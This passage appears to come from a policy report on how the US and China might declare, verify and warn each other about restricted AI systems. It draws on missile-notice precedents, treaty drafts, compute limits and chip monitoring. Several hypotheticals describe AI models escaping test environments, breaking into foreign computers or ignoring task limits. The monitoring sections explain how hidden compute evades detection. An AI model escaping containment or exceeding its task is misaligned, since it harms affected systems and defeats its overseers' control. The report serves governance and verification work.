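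An agency in that position needs a default policy, and there are good reasons to choose disclosure. A secret flaw is useful only until someone else finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency keeps 100 flaws secret and a rival would normally find five of them in a year. If the rival instead gets an equally good AI model after six months and finds 80, the agency loses most of its advantage, and American companies are exposed to attack through 80 flaws they don't know about. The agency also loses less by disclosing a flaw when it can use its model to look for another. The intelligence agencies could still argue for keeping a few especially valuable flaws secret, perhaps under a fixed limit.

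Disclosing every flaw at once would also cause problems, because the new bottleneck, according to Aspen Digital, is checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. In July 2026 the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon and Homeland Security. It collects flaws from many industries, ranks them and coordinates checks, according to the White House (2026). Siskind and Ummettala (2026) warn that such a collection will attract hackers. Anyone who stole the list would have much of what a restricted model could offer, without needing the model.

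The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) considers software flaws one at a time, so it has no procedure for an AI model that finds them. Its charter allows options between secrecy and full disclosure, such as advising people how to protect a system without describing the flaw. A government could similarly give a rival fixes or warnings without sharing the model that produced them.

### Twenty-four hours' notice

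A missile test can look like an attack for the first few minutes. In 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles from submarines, and the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference (Maloney 2024, *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*).

Under an agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1988, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice states the planned date, launch area and impact area, and covers a four-day window. It doesn't have to explain the purpose of the test or how well the missile works (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Miscalculation*).

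The notices travel through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to create in 1987. Translators and experts staff the centres. The centres gradually began handling the messages that most other arms agreements require, so they are in regular use, unlike a line reserved for emergencies.

The agreement has outlasted nearly all other arms control agreements between the United States and Russia. In 2023, Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, but said it was still sending notices. It also warned Washington before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. Most compliance records are confidential, so Alberque and colleagues judge compliance from official statements and the fact that neither side has accused the other of breaking the agreement.

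Part of the explanation is that a notice requires the sender to give up very little and protects it from a mistaken counterattack. The negotiators also handled notices separately from the much larger START treaty on nuclear weapons and finished within weeks, while START took until 1991. START required each side to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, which is closer to disclosing test results. Those provisions lapsed in 2009, but the simple notices continue.

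### The centre that never opened

In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the warning had not reached the radar crew. This was one of several scares that made the American and Russian governments want to share more information, and in June 2000 they agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have worked there around the clock, exchanging what their countries' early-warning systems detected, including launches by other states.

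The centre never opened. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, prioritised missile defence, and the United States and Russia argued about funding, taxes and liability for accidents. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on wider notices while NATO's missile defences advanced. The Obama administration tried again, but both governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Maloney writes that New START carried the 2000 agreements forward, but Alberque and colleagues, in a much more detailed history, treat both agreements as failures.

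Under the 1988 agreement, each country had to announce its own actions. The centre would have required them to share what their sensors could detect and to run a building together, which gave them far more to disagree about. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notices last and that broad, intrusive systems often fail. The dispute over missile defence might have ended a smaller project too, but the pattern is a reason to be wary of starting AI cooperation with a joint testing centre.

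### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's missile launches without inspectors, but their instruments couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate and, as Daley points out, neither came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

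To illustrate what the four extra inspections might have achieved, suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and the inspectors randomly choose which to inspect.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections catch at least one | Chance that 7 inspections catch at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

A country that needed five nuclear tests to develop a weapon would run a serious risk of being caught even with only three inspections, while one that needed a single test would probably escape detection even with seven. Secret AI development may be closer to the single-test case, since one successful training run can produce a model that its owner can copy freely. A few random inspections might therefore deter secret AI development less than secret nuclear testing.

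Opponents of a test ban also exploited real technical doubts. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the signal. Opponents assumed conditions in which this would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects the same arguments over hidden training runs, and recommends that scientists from both sides test monitoring methods together before governments commit to positions. Scientists did this for the later comprehensive test ban, but their work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

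### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries in 2008. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the military link during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023.

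The technology wasn't the main obstacle. Karson and Koh object that calls on the military link require 48 hours' notice, though Alberque and colleagues say that emergencies are exempt. They put more weight on the Communist Party's insistence on political control over direct contact with the United States. The Pentagon also believes that China uses military talks to reward or punish American behaviour. Beijing is reluctant because it fears that a safety net would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

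The military link did work several times in 2018, and China made a call for the first time in 2019. Other countries have stayed silent too. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan's airspace. It didn't use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and took two days to acknowledge the accident. The two countries' agreement on missile notices didn't cover cruise missiles.

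China has been more willing to give notice of missile launches than to answer crisis calls. In 2009, China and Russia agreed to notify each other of certain long-range launches in the other's direction, and they extended the agreement in 2020. China has no such agreement with the United States, possibly because American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch. But it warned the United States about 24 hours before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. China probably prefers scheduled messages because officials can approve them in advance, whereas someone answering a crisis call has to improvise.

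### From missile launches to AI models

Satellites and radar detect missile launches whether or not anyone announces them, so a false launch notice wouldn't deceive a rival government for long. The rival would have to take most of a notice about an AI model on trust, because satellites can't detect that a company has finished training a model or what the model can do. An AI notice would therefore reassure the rival less than a launch notice.

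Missile launch notices are valuable because they explain something the other side is about to see anyway. The closest equivalent in AI is an incident that crosses a border, such as a model that escapes from its test environment and breaks into foreign computers. The foreign government would see the attack and might assume that a state had ordered it. A quick message saying it was an accident would serve much the same purpose as a launch notice, even if that government still wanted proof. The missile precedent therefore supports warnings about incidents more strongly than announcements of new models.

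A missile launch is also over within an hour, while a model can keep changing, as Mythos Preview did between its two rounds of British tests. A single notice would soon be out of date, and even the VEP's yearly reviews would be too slow. Nor can a government announce what strangers will do with weights they have downloaded, as it can announce its own next missile test. As with encryption, any restriction or warning should therefore come before anyone publishes the model.

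Three lessons don't depend on these differences. Small agreements are easier to finish when negotiators keep them separate from large ones. Regular messages keep a communication channel staffed. A warning also has to reach someone who understands it, as the Norwegian rocket incident showed.

Ownership is the hardest difference to overcome. Russia and the United States send notices about missiles that their own armed forces launch, but private companies build most of the AI systems in question. Each government would first need its companies to report what they had built, which the voluntary American review doesn't require.

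## Proposals for agreed restrictions and mutual disclosure

Two rival governments could agree to restrict the same AI systems, or each could choose its own restrictions and tell the other about them. Agreed restrictions are more demanding because both governments need a common definition of a dangerous system and a way to detect violations. The most detailed proposal so far starts with disclosure and moves to restrictions later.

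### A common capability threshold

The simplest agreement would name a dangerous ability and forbid the general release of any model that has it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the risks of very advanced AI. As a modest start, it proposes that the United States and China develop common standards for testing models that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and for publishing those models' weights.

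Biological weapons are a sensible first subject for an agreement because neither government gains if a terrorist gets one. Hacking is harder to agree on because intelligence agencies want the ability for themselves.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied many of the American positions. Two governments can also worry about the same risk but disagree on the safety standard a system must meet.

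A pass mark means little unless both governments test in the same way. A government that wanted to release a model would have a reason to test it badly, for example with the safeguards on or with a small budget. A common standard would therefore have to specify the budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on, as well as the score. The two governments would also need to write new tests together, because the American cyber benchmark is classified.

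### Limits on training compute

The full MIRI draft bases its limits mainly on training compute. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to do so safely. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would prohibit training another model like it. People could keep using existing models.

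Other drafts set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed them.

Any fixed limit also loosens as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, 100 times the MIRI limit, developers could reach it legally in about four years at the slowest of these rates and in little more than one at the fastest. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better AI algorithms. Inspectors would find this research much harder to check than chips, and would have to rely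 largely on interviews and whistleblowers.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would monitor chips and could test any model trained within the limits. It could give member governments a summary of the results, but not access to each other's models. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence, even in countries that had not signed.

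That last provision creates a problem for disclosure, because a government that declares its data centres would be giving its rival a list of targets. To address this, the draft allows force only when there is credible evidence of a violation, and requires it to stop once the threat is gone. This might not reassure a suspicious government, although its rival could probably locate the largest sites anyway.

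Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that it could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices and risks. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller, or that expects to win the race safely, has little reason to sign.

### Six stages towards a treaty

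The MIRI draft includes a path to the treaty, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments begin to track AI chips and declare some of what they find.
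2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure channels to each other. The two governments exchange confidential disclosures every year and give notice of large training runs and deployments.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to check how each side uses its chips.
4. The treaty takes effect, with other countries joining.
5. Researchers use the extra time to work on safety, and governments prepare for the economic and political effects.
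6. The world builds superintelligence using the solutions they have found.

The annual disclosures in the second stage are the part most relevant to limited-access systems. Each government would describe its "high-consequence" AI systems, including their purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs them, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but would not disclose weights or algorithms. The disclosures would cover models that companies had never announced, so they would go further than exchanging the test reports that developers already publish.

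The list covers the first two levels of disclosure, a system's existence and its abilities, but omits most of the third because it doesn't mention safeguards or users. This gap is strange, since a rival that learns of a powerful hacking model will want to know who can use it and what prevents misuse. Adding a general description of safeguards would have little downside.

AI also changes quickly enough that a company could build a system, use it and lose its lead between two annual disclosures. Notices of large training runs and deployments would fill part of this gap, but they would not cover major improvements made to a model without a large new run.

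Nobody would check the early disclosures by inspection, because the two governments would only start testing verification methods in the third stage. The disclosures could still be useful because they would give each side a written record to compare with its own intelligence, and a discovered lie would damage the chances of a treaty. A government that wanted warning but no treaty could stop after the second stage.

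### What a government knows about its own companies

A government can declare to a rival only the systems it knows about. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. They call policymakers' focus on external release a serious blind spot. They propose that companies give selected government agencies a report on each system's abilities, test results and safety measures before staff start using it. In return, the government might help with energy supplies or security.

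Some reporting duties already exist in California, where Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

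Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists a 24-hour deadline for cases where people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Plural Policy, a service that tracks state bills, notes that companies submit the internal-use summaries confidentially and that the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

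New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It includes the same kind of quarterly summary, and incident reports must state whether internal use of a model played a part, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. In Europe, a code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model internally, including to build other models. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. China's filing rules seem not to cover such models.

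Existing American reporting duties wouldn't give a president the information needed to complete a declaration to Beijing. Companies must send summaries of their risk assessments to a state office, not to Washington, and those summaries need not list all their models. The federal review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and deals with models close to release. A federal reporting duty would close the gap, and New York has left room for one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that developers may satisfy the state's incident rules by following federal rules that its regulator accepts as equivalent.

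Charnock and colleagues have worked out what a useful domestic report would contain. They would start with four items:

- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards the internal models have;
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

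Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Barnett would make reporting mandatory, extend it to stocks of AI chips, and protect whistleblowers. Barnett also suggests placing permanent inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations.

Companies may object that the Chinese government would learn their secrets. Their own government can address this by keeping the domestic report separate from the foreign declaration. A company might give its regulator twenty pages on a model, and the regulator might pass only half a page to the rival government. The law could list in advance which items may be shared abroad. The government would still have to protect the full reports from spies. There is some evidence that companies will be open with outsiders they trust. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI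 each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

The diplomats writing a declaration may not have clearance to know which AI systems their country's intelligence agencies hold. They could limit the declaration to company-held systems, provided that they state this limit in it. A supposedly complete declaration that left out the agencies' models would do more harm than good if the rival found out.

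### Announcing training runs in advance

Daley proposes an agreement that gives warning without limiting what either side builds. The United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute before it started, and would ban undeclared ones. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips. If they didn't match, the secretariat could ask for limited access to the site.

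Advance notice of a training run resembles a missile-launch notice, except that the rival cannot simply watch the event to see whether the notice was true. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could report before a run, including its dates, expected compute, data, the model's expected abilities, the site and its security, and who will test the model. Several of these items should agree with one another, so the rival can check them against each other.

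For example, suppose a company declares that it will use 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work at 40% of that rate, the chips will do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If the company declared only 5 × 10²⁵, about five-sixths of the work would be unexplained. There might be an innocent reason, such as repairs or a second project, but the secretariat would know to ask about the difference.

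The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar scheme in which a cloud company confirms that a developer has notified its government, or an international body, before renting the developer a large amount of computing power. This gives the government a source of information besides the developer. The scheme works less well for developers that own their data centres, since they would be confirming their own notices.

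Belfield had in mind disclosure to the public and a company's own government, and some items look riskier to disclose to a rival. A spy could use the start date and site to work out when and where to look. The expected level of ability gives competitors a target. Describing the training data could be very useful for safety, because a model trained on biological sequences deserves closer testing, but it could also reveal which data the developer thinks are valuable. It could be enough to tell a rival government the start date, a range for compute and whether the training data include biological data.

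### Exchanging test results and internal capabilities

Governments can't tell from a notice about a training run what the finished model will do. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest that governments exchange the results of evaluations and of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. They argue that these results show what a model can do while revealing less about how its developer built it. They would begin with countries that had signed an American-led declaration on military AI, so their first step is easier than an exchange with China.

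Another proposal is for joint exercises at which each side watches the other's model at work in a controlled setting. This would be more convincing than a written score. If trust grew, the two sides could later swap the prompts their testers use. Swapping prompts that test for the most dangerous abilities seems unwise, since attackers could use them too.

An exchange of information could also help after an accident, because a government's claim that an attack was a malfunction is easier to believe if it has already told its rival that the model sometimes ignores the limits of its task. Two of the four writers worked at OpenAI, which would benefit from being included in the talks, but that interest doesn't weaken this argument.

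Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that tests give only a partial view of a model. A government could also choose to share only flattering results, but agreeing on the tests before either side runs them would make this harder.

Barnett proposes a broader but less developed exchange of data-centre locations and updates on internal capabilities, with no set schedule, form or inspector. Barnett sees it partly as a foundation for later verification and partly as a way for governments to decide when both should stop. The timing matters because neither side could prove that it had deleted a dangerous model after training it.

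### Warning of an incident

Karson and Koh, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose the narrowest arrangement. The United States and China would open a channel for AI incidents and promise only to talk. An incident means a sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for a large, urgent response. Slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less reliable, don't count.

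Civilian agencies would run the channel, because governments cut back military contacts first when relations worsen. The State Department could lead the American side, with technical help from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Officials on both sides would exchange routine messages to stay in practice.

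A three-tier framework would set when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Karson and Koh's provisional recommendations don't yet define the tiers, but they build on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A routine exchange about a new kind of failure should be less urgent and involve fewer senior officials than a warning that a model is attacking hospitals.

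The channel would exclude accusations, intelligence and clear attacks by a state, but nobody may know in the first hours whether a state is responsible. If an escaped American model broke into a Chinese company, a useful first message would give the time, the kind of system, the internet addresses it was using and what its owner was doing to stop it. China could check the addresses against its own logs within minutes.

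One objection is that Beijing may demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. Karson and Koh reply that Beijing has less leverage if both governments think they need the warnings, and they see signs that both increasingly do. Another objection is that companies don't yet report incidents reliably to either government. Karson and Koh would start setting up the channel anyway, because that will take time, and improve domestic reporting alongside it. That is reasonable for a channel that requires so little, though a government that stayed silent because no company had told it about an incident might look as if it were hiding something.

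The table compares the disclosure designs and the full MIRI treaty.

| Design | What is declared | To whom | When | How it is checked | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large chip clusters and training runs above 10²² operations | Joint technical body | Before a run | Inspectors, chip monitoring, intelligence | Models; governments see test summaries |
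| Annual disclosures (Scher and colleagues) | Purpose, capabilities, hardware, data centres | Rival government | Yearly, plus notice of large runs | No inspections at first | Weights and algorithms |
| Advance declaration (Daley) | Large training runs | Joint secretariat | Before a run | Chip records, limited site access | The training process, as far as possible |
| Test exchange (Shoker and colleagues) | Evaluation and red-team results | Participating governments | No fixed schedule | Joint exercises | How the model works |
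| Reciprocal sharing (Barnett) | Data-centre sites, internal capabilities | Rival government | Regular updates | Not specified | Not specified |
| Incident channel (Karson and Koh) | Technical facts about an incident | Civilian agencies | During an emergency, plus routine messages | No formal checks | Intelligence, views on who is to blame |

### What monitoring can show

Most verification proposals focus on AI chips because they are physical, expensive and made in very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in declared data centres, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

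Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or chillers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

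The table shows what hidden clusters could do, again assuming that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary building |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Usually, unless someone hides it |
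| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |

A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the MIRI limit in a month. This helps explain why the draft would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce by satellite, but it would allow most of the past year's frontier models.

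Sales records help investigators find chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public estimates suggest.

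Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) contrasts this new, non-invasive method with inspections, which are well established but invasive. It suggests using checks on exported chips as a trial for later AI agreements. The timing method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret identifying key and uses it elsewhere.

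The next step is to find out what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They could also limit how much data can move between groups of chips. This would make a large training run very slow but still let the chips answer users' questions, which requires much less data to move between groups. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, which avoids the need for a processor that both governments trust.

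Most of these methods need years of work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether verification built into chips could ever satisfy rival states. Optimists expect it to reach production at scale in two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Inspectors could start much sooner if governments let them in.

### Why monitoring chips does not reveal abilities

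A count of operations measures how much computation the chips have done, but the same amount can produce a weak or a strong model, depending on the data and training methods. The power and network meters that governments could fit to existing chips have the same weakness because they can't show what a computation contains. A developer can also make a model more capable without a new training run by letting it reason for longer. Daley therefore treats compute as a warning sign that needs regular revision.

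Monitoring is even less useful for a system that already exists. Running a finished model takes so few chips that a government could use a secret hacking model in an ordinary office building. Finding out what such a model can do requires testing it.

A rival could test a model without receiving its weights. The test could take place in a trusted execution environment, where a chip runs only code that both sides have approved. One side supplies the model, the other supplies the test questions, and both see only the score. Some current Nvidia chips have a version of this feature. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and inspectors would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a neutral data centre that both parties build and guard together, which would reduce the risk of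 tampering but take much longer to arrange.

Even a successful test couldn't show that the owner had no better model elsewhere.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets applies to all of these methods. Daley argues that in AI the trade-off can get worse with each attempt to solve it. Fear of spying leads a government to share less data, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stronger checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

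Better analysis can let a rival learn more from the data a government discloses. Harmless-looking totals of chip use over time might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, the totals might reveal when the next model is due. A government also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems will be able to work out from data it hands over today.

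Monitoring tools can improve and still leave two governments further from agreement. In an invented example, both governments would accept a 60% chance of catching a large secret training run, and weekly totals of chip use provide it. Then new software makes it possible to work out a company's research schedule from weekly totals, so one government offers only monthly ones, which lowers the chance to 40%. The same software also improves detection, raising the chance to 50%, but legislators on the other side have heard about new ways to hide a run and now want 70%.

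Daley suggests two ways to slow the loop. The first is to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information. Before either side accepted a tool, technicians would test what it revealed, including after repeated use, and the inspected government would get proof of what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a whole system under attack from a state. The second is for a panel trusted by both sides to test claims about evasion under conditions agreed in advance. An opponent of the treaty would then find it harder to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification had failed.

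The argument for this loop is plausible and comes from arms control, but nobody has yet observed the loop in an AI agreement. It matters most for designs that place instruments or inspectors inside data centres. A short annual declaration that each side compares with its own intelligence mostly avoids the problem but provides weaker proof.

Inspectors also need to detect violations quickly, because if they discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model, it is too late to prevent the run. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that can start small, such as extra inspections.

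### A sample declaration

The fictional declaration below combines the annual disclosures in the MIRI draft with items from Belfield and from Charnock and colleagues. In it, Country A tells its rival, Country B, about Heron, a model that a private company restricts to selected users.

| Field | Entry | What reassures B | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Heron, held by a private company; no public version | A has admitted that the system exists | There is something worth copying or stealing |
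| Purpose | Finding software flaws; writing research code | The stated aim is defensive | The same skill is useful for attacks |
| Training | 10 January to 24 February; 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations | The run was not unusually large | How fast A can train a model |
| Site | One 50-megawatt data centre, region named | B can look for it on satellite pictures | A target for spies, though one B could probably find |
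| Test result | Took over the agreed test network in 6 of 10 attempts, safeguards off | B can judge the danger and prepare | How far ahead A is |
| Users | 400 staff and 30 domestic organisations; no military use | Few people can misuse it | Whom to recruit or impersonate |
| Safeguards | Full logs; human approval for action outside test networks | Accidents and misuse are less likely | Little, unless A describes particular filters |
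| Independence | Works for up to 10 hours alone; experts review 70% of its changes to training code | People still supervise it | How far A has automated AI research |
| Security | Weights meet the agreed standard; no known theft | Criminals are less likely to get it | An admission of weak security would attract thieves |
| Incidents | One escape from a test environment, stopped in 20 minutes | A reports bad news too | A weakness in A's containment |
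| Next run | A larger one within six months | The next model will be less of a surprise | A deadline to beat |
| Withheld | Weights, algorithms, training data, unfixed flaws, details of monitors | – | – |

B can check a few of these entries. A 50-megawatt site holds roughly 50,000 chips, which could complete about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 45 days, within the declared range. B's satellites should show a data centre of the right size in the right region. If B's agents have reported a much larger training run, B can ask about the difference.

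Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the declaration is honest, and has a 60% chance of spotting an inconsistency if it is false. If B finds none, the chance that the declaration is honest rises to 71%. This result is useful but far from proof, and the calculation assumes that a lie would affect the entries B can check. A careful liar would lie in an entry B can't check, most likely the claim that the military doesn't use Heron.

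That claim would do the most to calm B if B believed it, but also the most damage if it proved false. After the reports about the National Security Agency and Mythos, an American government might be unable to make it. B could also draw conclusions from a blank field. To prevent this, the two governments could agree to omit military use from every declaration and discuss it elsewhere.

The entry on independence is the next most sensitive. It shows whether people still control the work, but a rival that learns how much of A's research is automated may hurry to automate its own. A could give a broad range, such as "more than half", or report only that its review meets a common standard. The test result could also be a range, since B doesn't need to know whether Heron succeeded six times or seven. The entry on safeguards should stay because it reveals little sensitive information.

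### Objections to declaring anything

Some critics would object that the leading country gives away more than it gets, because its declaration describes better systems. For the United States, the difference may be smaller than it looks, because developers already publish their test results and Washington would mainly add systems that companies have not announced. In return, it would learn about Chinese systems that it may know about only through spies. The objection is much stronger if the leader expects its advantage to become permanent.

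A voluntary declaration cannot stop a dishonest government from leaving out its most dangerous system. But that government could also hide the system if there were no declarations, so its rival is worse off only if the declaration makes the rival less watchful. Both governments should therefore keep spying on each other's AI programmes and treat declarations as one more source of intelligence.

A declaration could also help thieves steal the model's weights. The best protection is to leave out what a thief needs most, including the company's name, the exact building and the names of staff. The rival government may guess the company anyway, because so few could build such a model. A government that doubts its companies' security should improve it before declaring anything, though if the doubt is justified, the rival may already have the weights.

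The forms could become routine and contain nothing new. Charnock and colleagues discuss a similar risk in domestic reports and pass on a proposal to match the length of a report to how much has changed. A government could confirm in one line that an old system had not changed, and fill in the full form only for a new model or a large jump in ability. Officials would then have less to read and could notice important changes more easily.

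## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials had also described other understandings in speeches and interviews, including one on military decisions. The written commitments come from summit summaries rather than treaties, so they are not legally binding. But each government has published them in its own name, which makes them harder to deny than an official's spoken remarks.

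### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, the subject Beijing cared about most. The talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round.

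When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of the meeting.

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). There was also talk of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups, but Guo's statement didn't mention it.

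Such a protocol would have come closer to an agreed restriction than anything the two governments have published. They would have had to decide which models were too dangerous for criminals to have, and then stop companies from publishing the weights. Neither government's current approach to open-weight models does that. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still only hoped to start discussing protocols. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including non-state actors and AI agents that escape human control.

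### The September agreement

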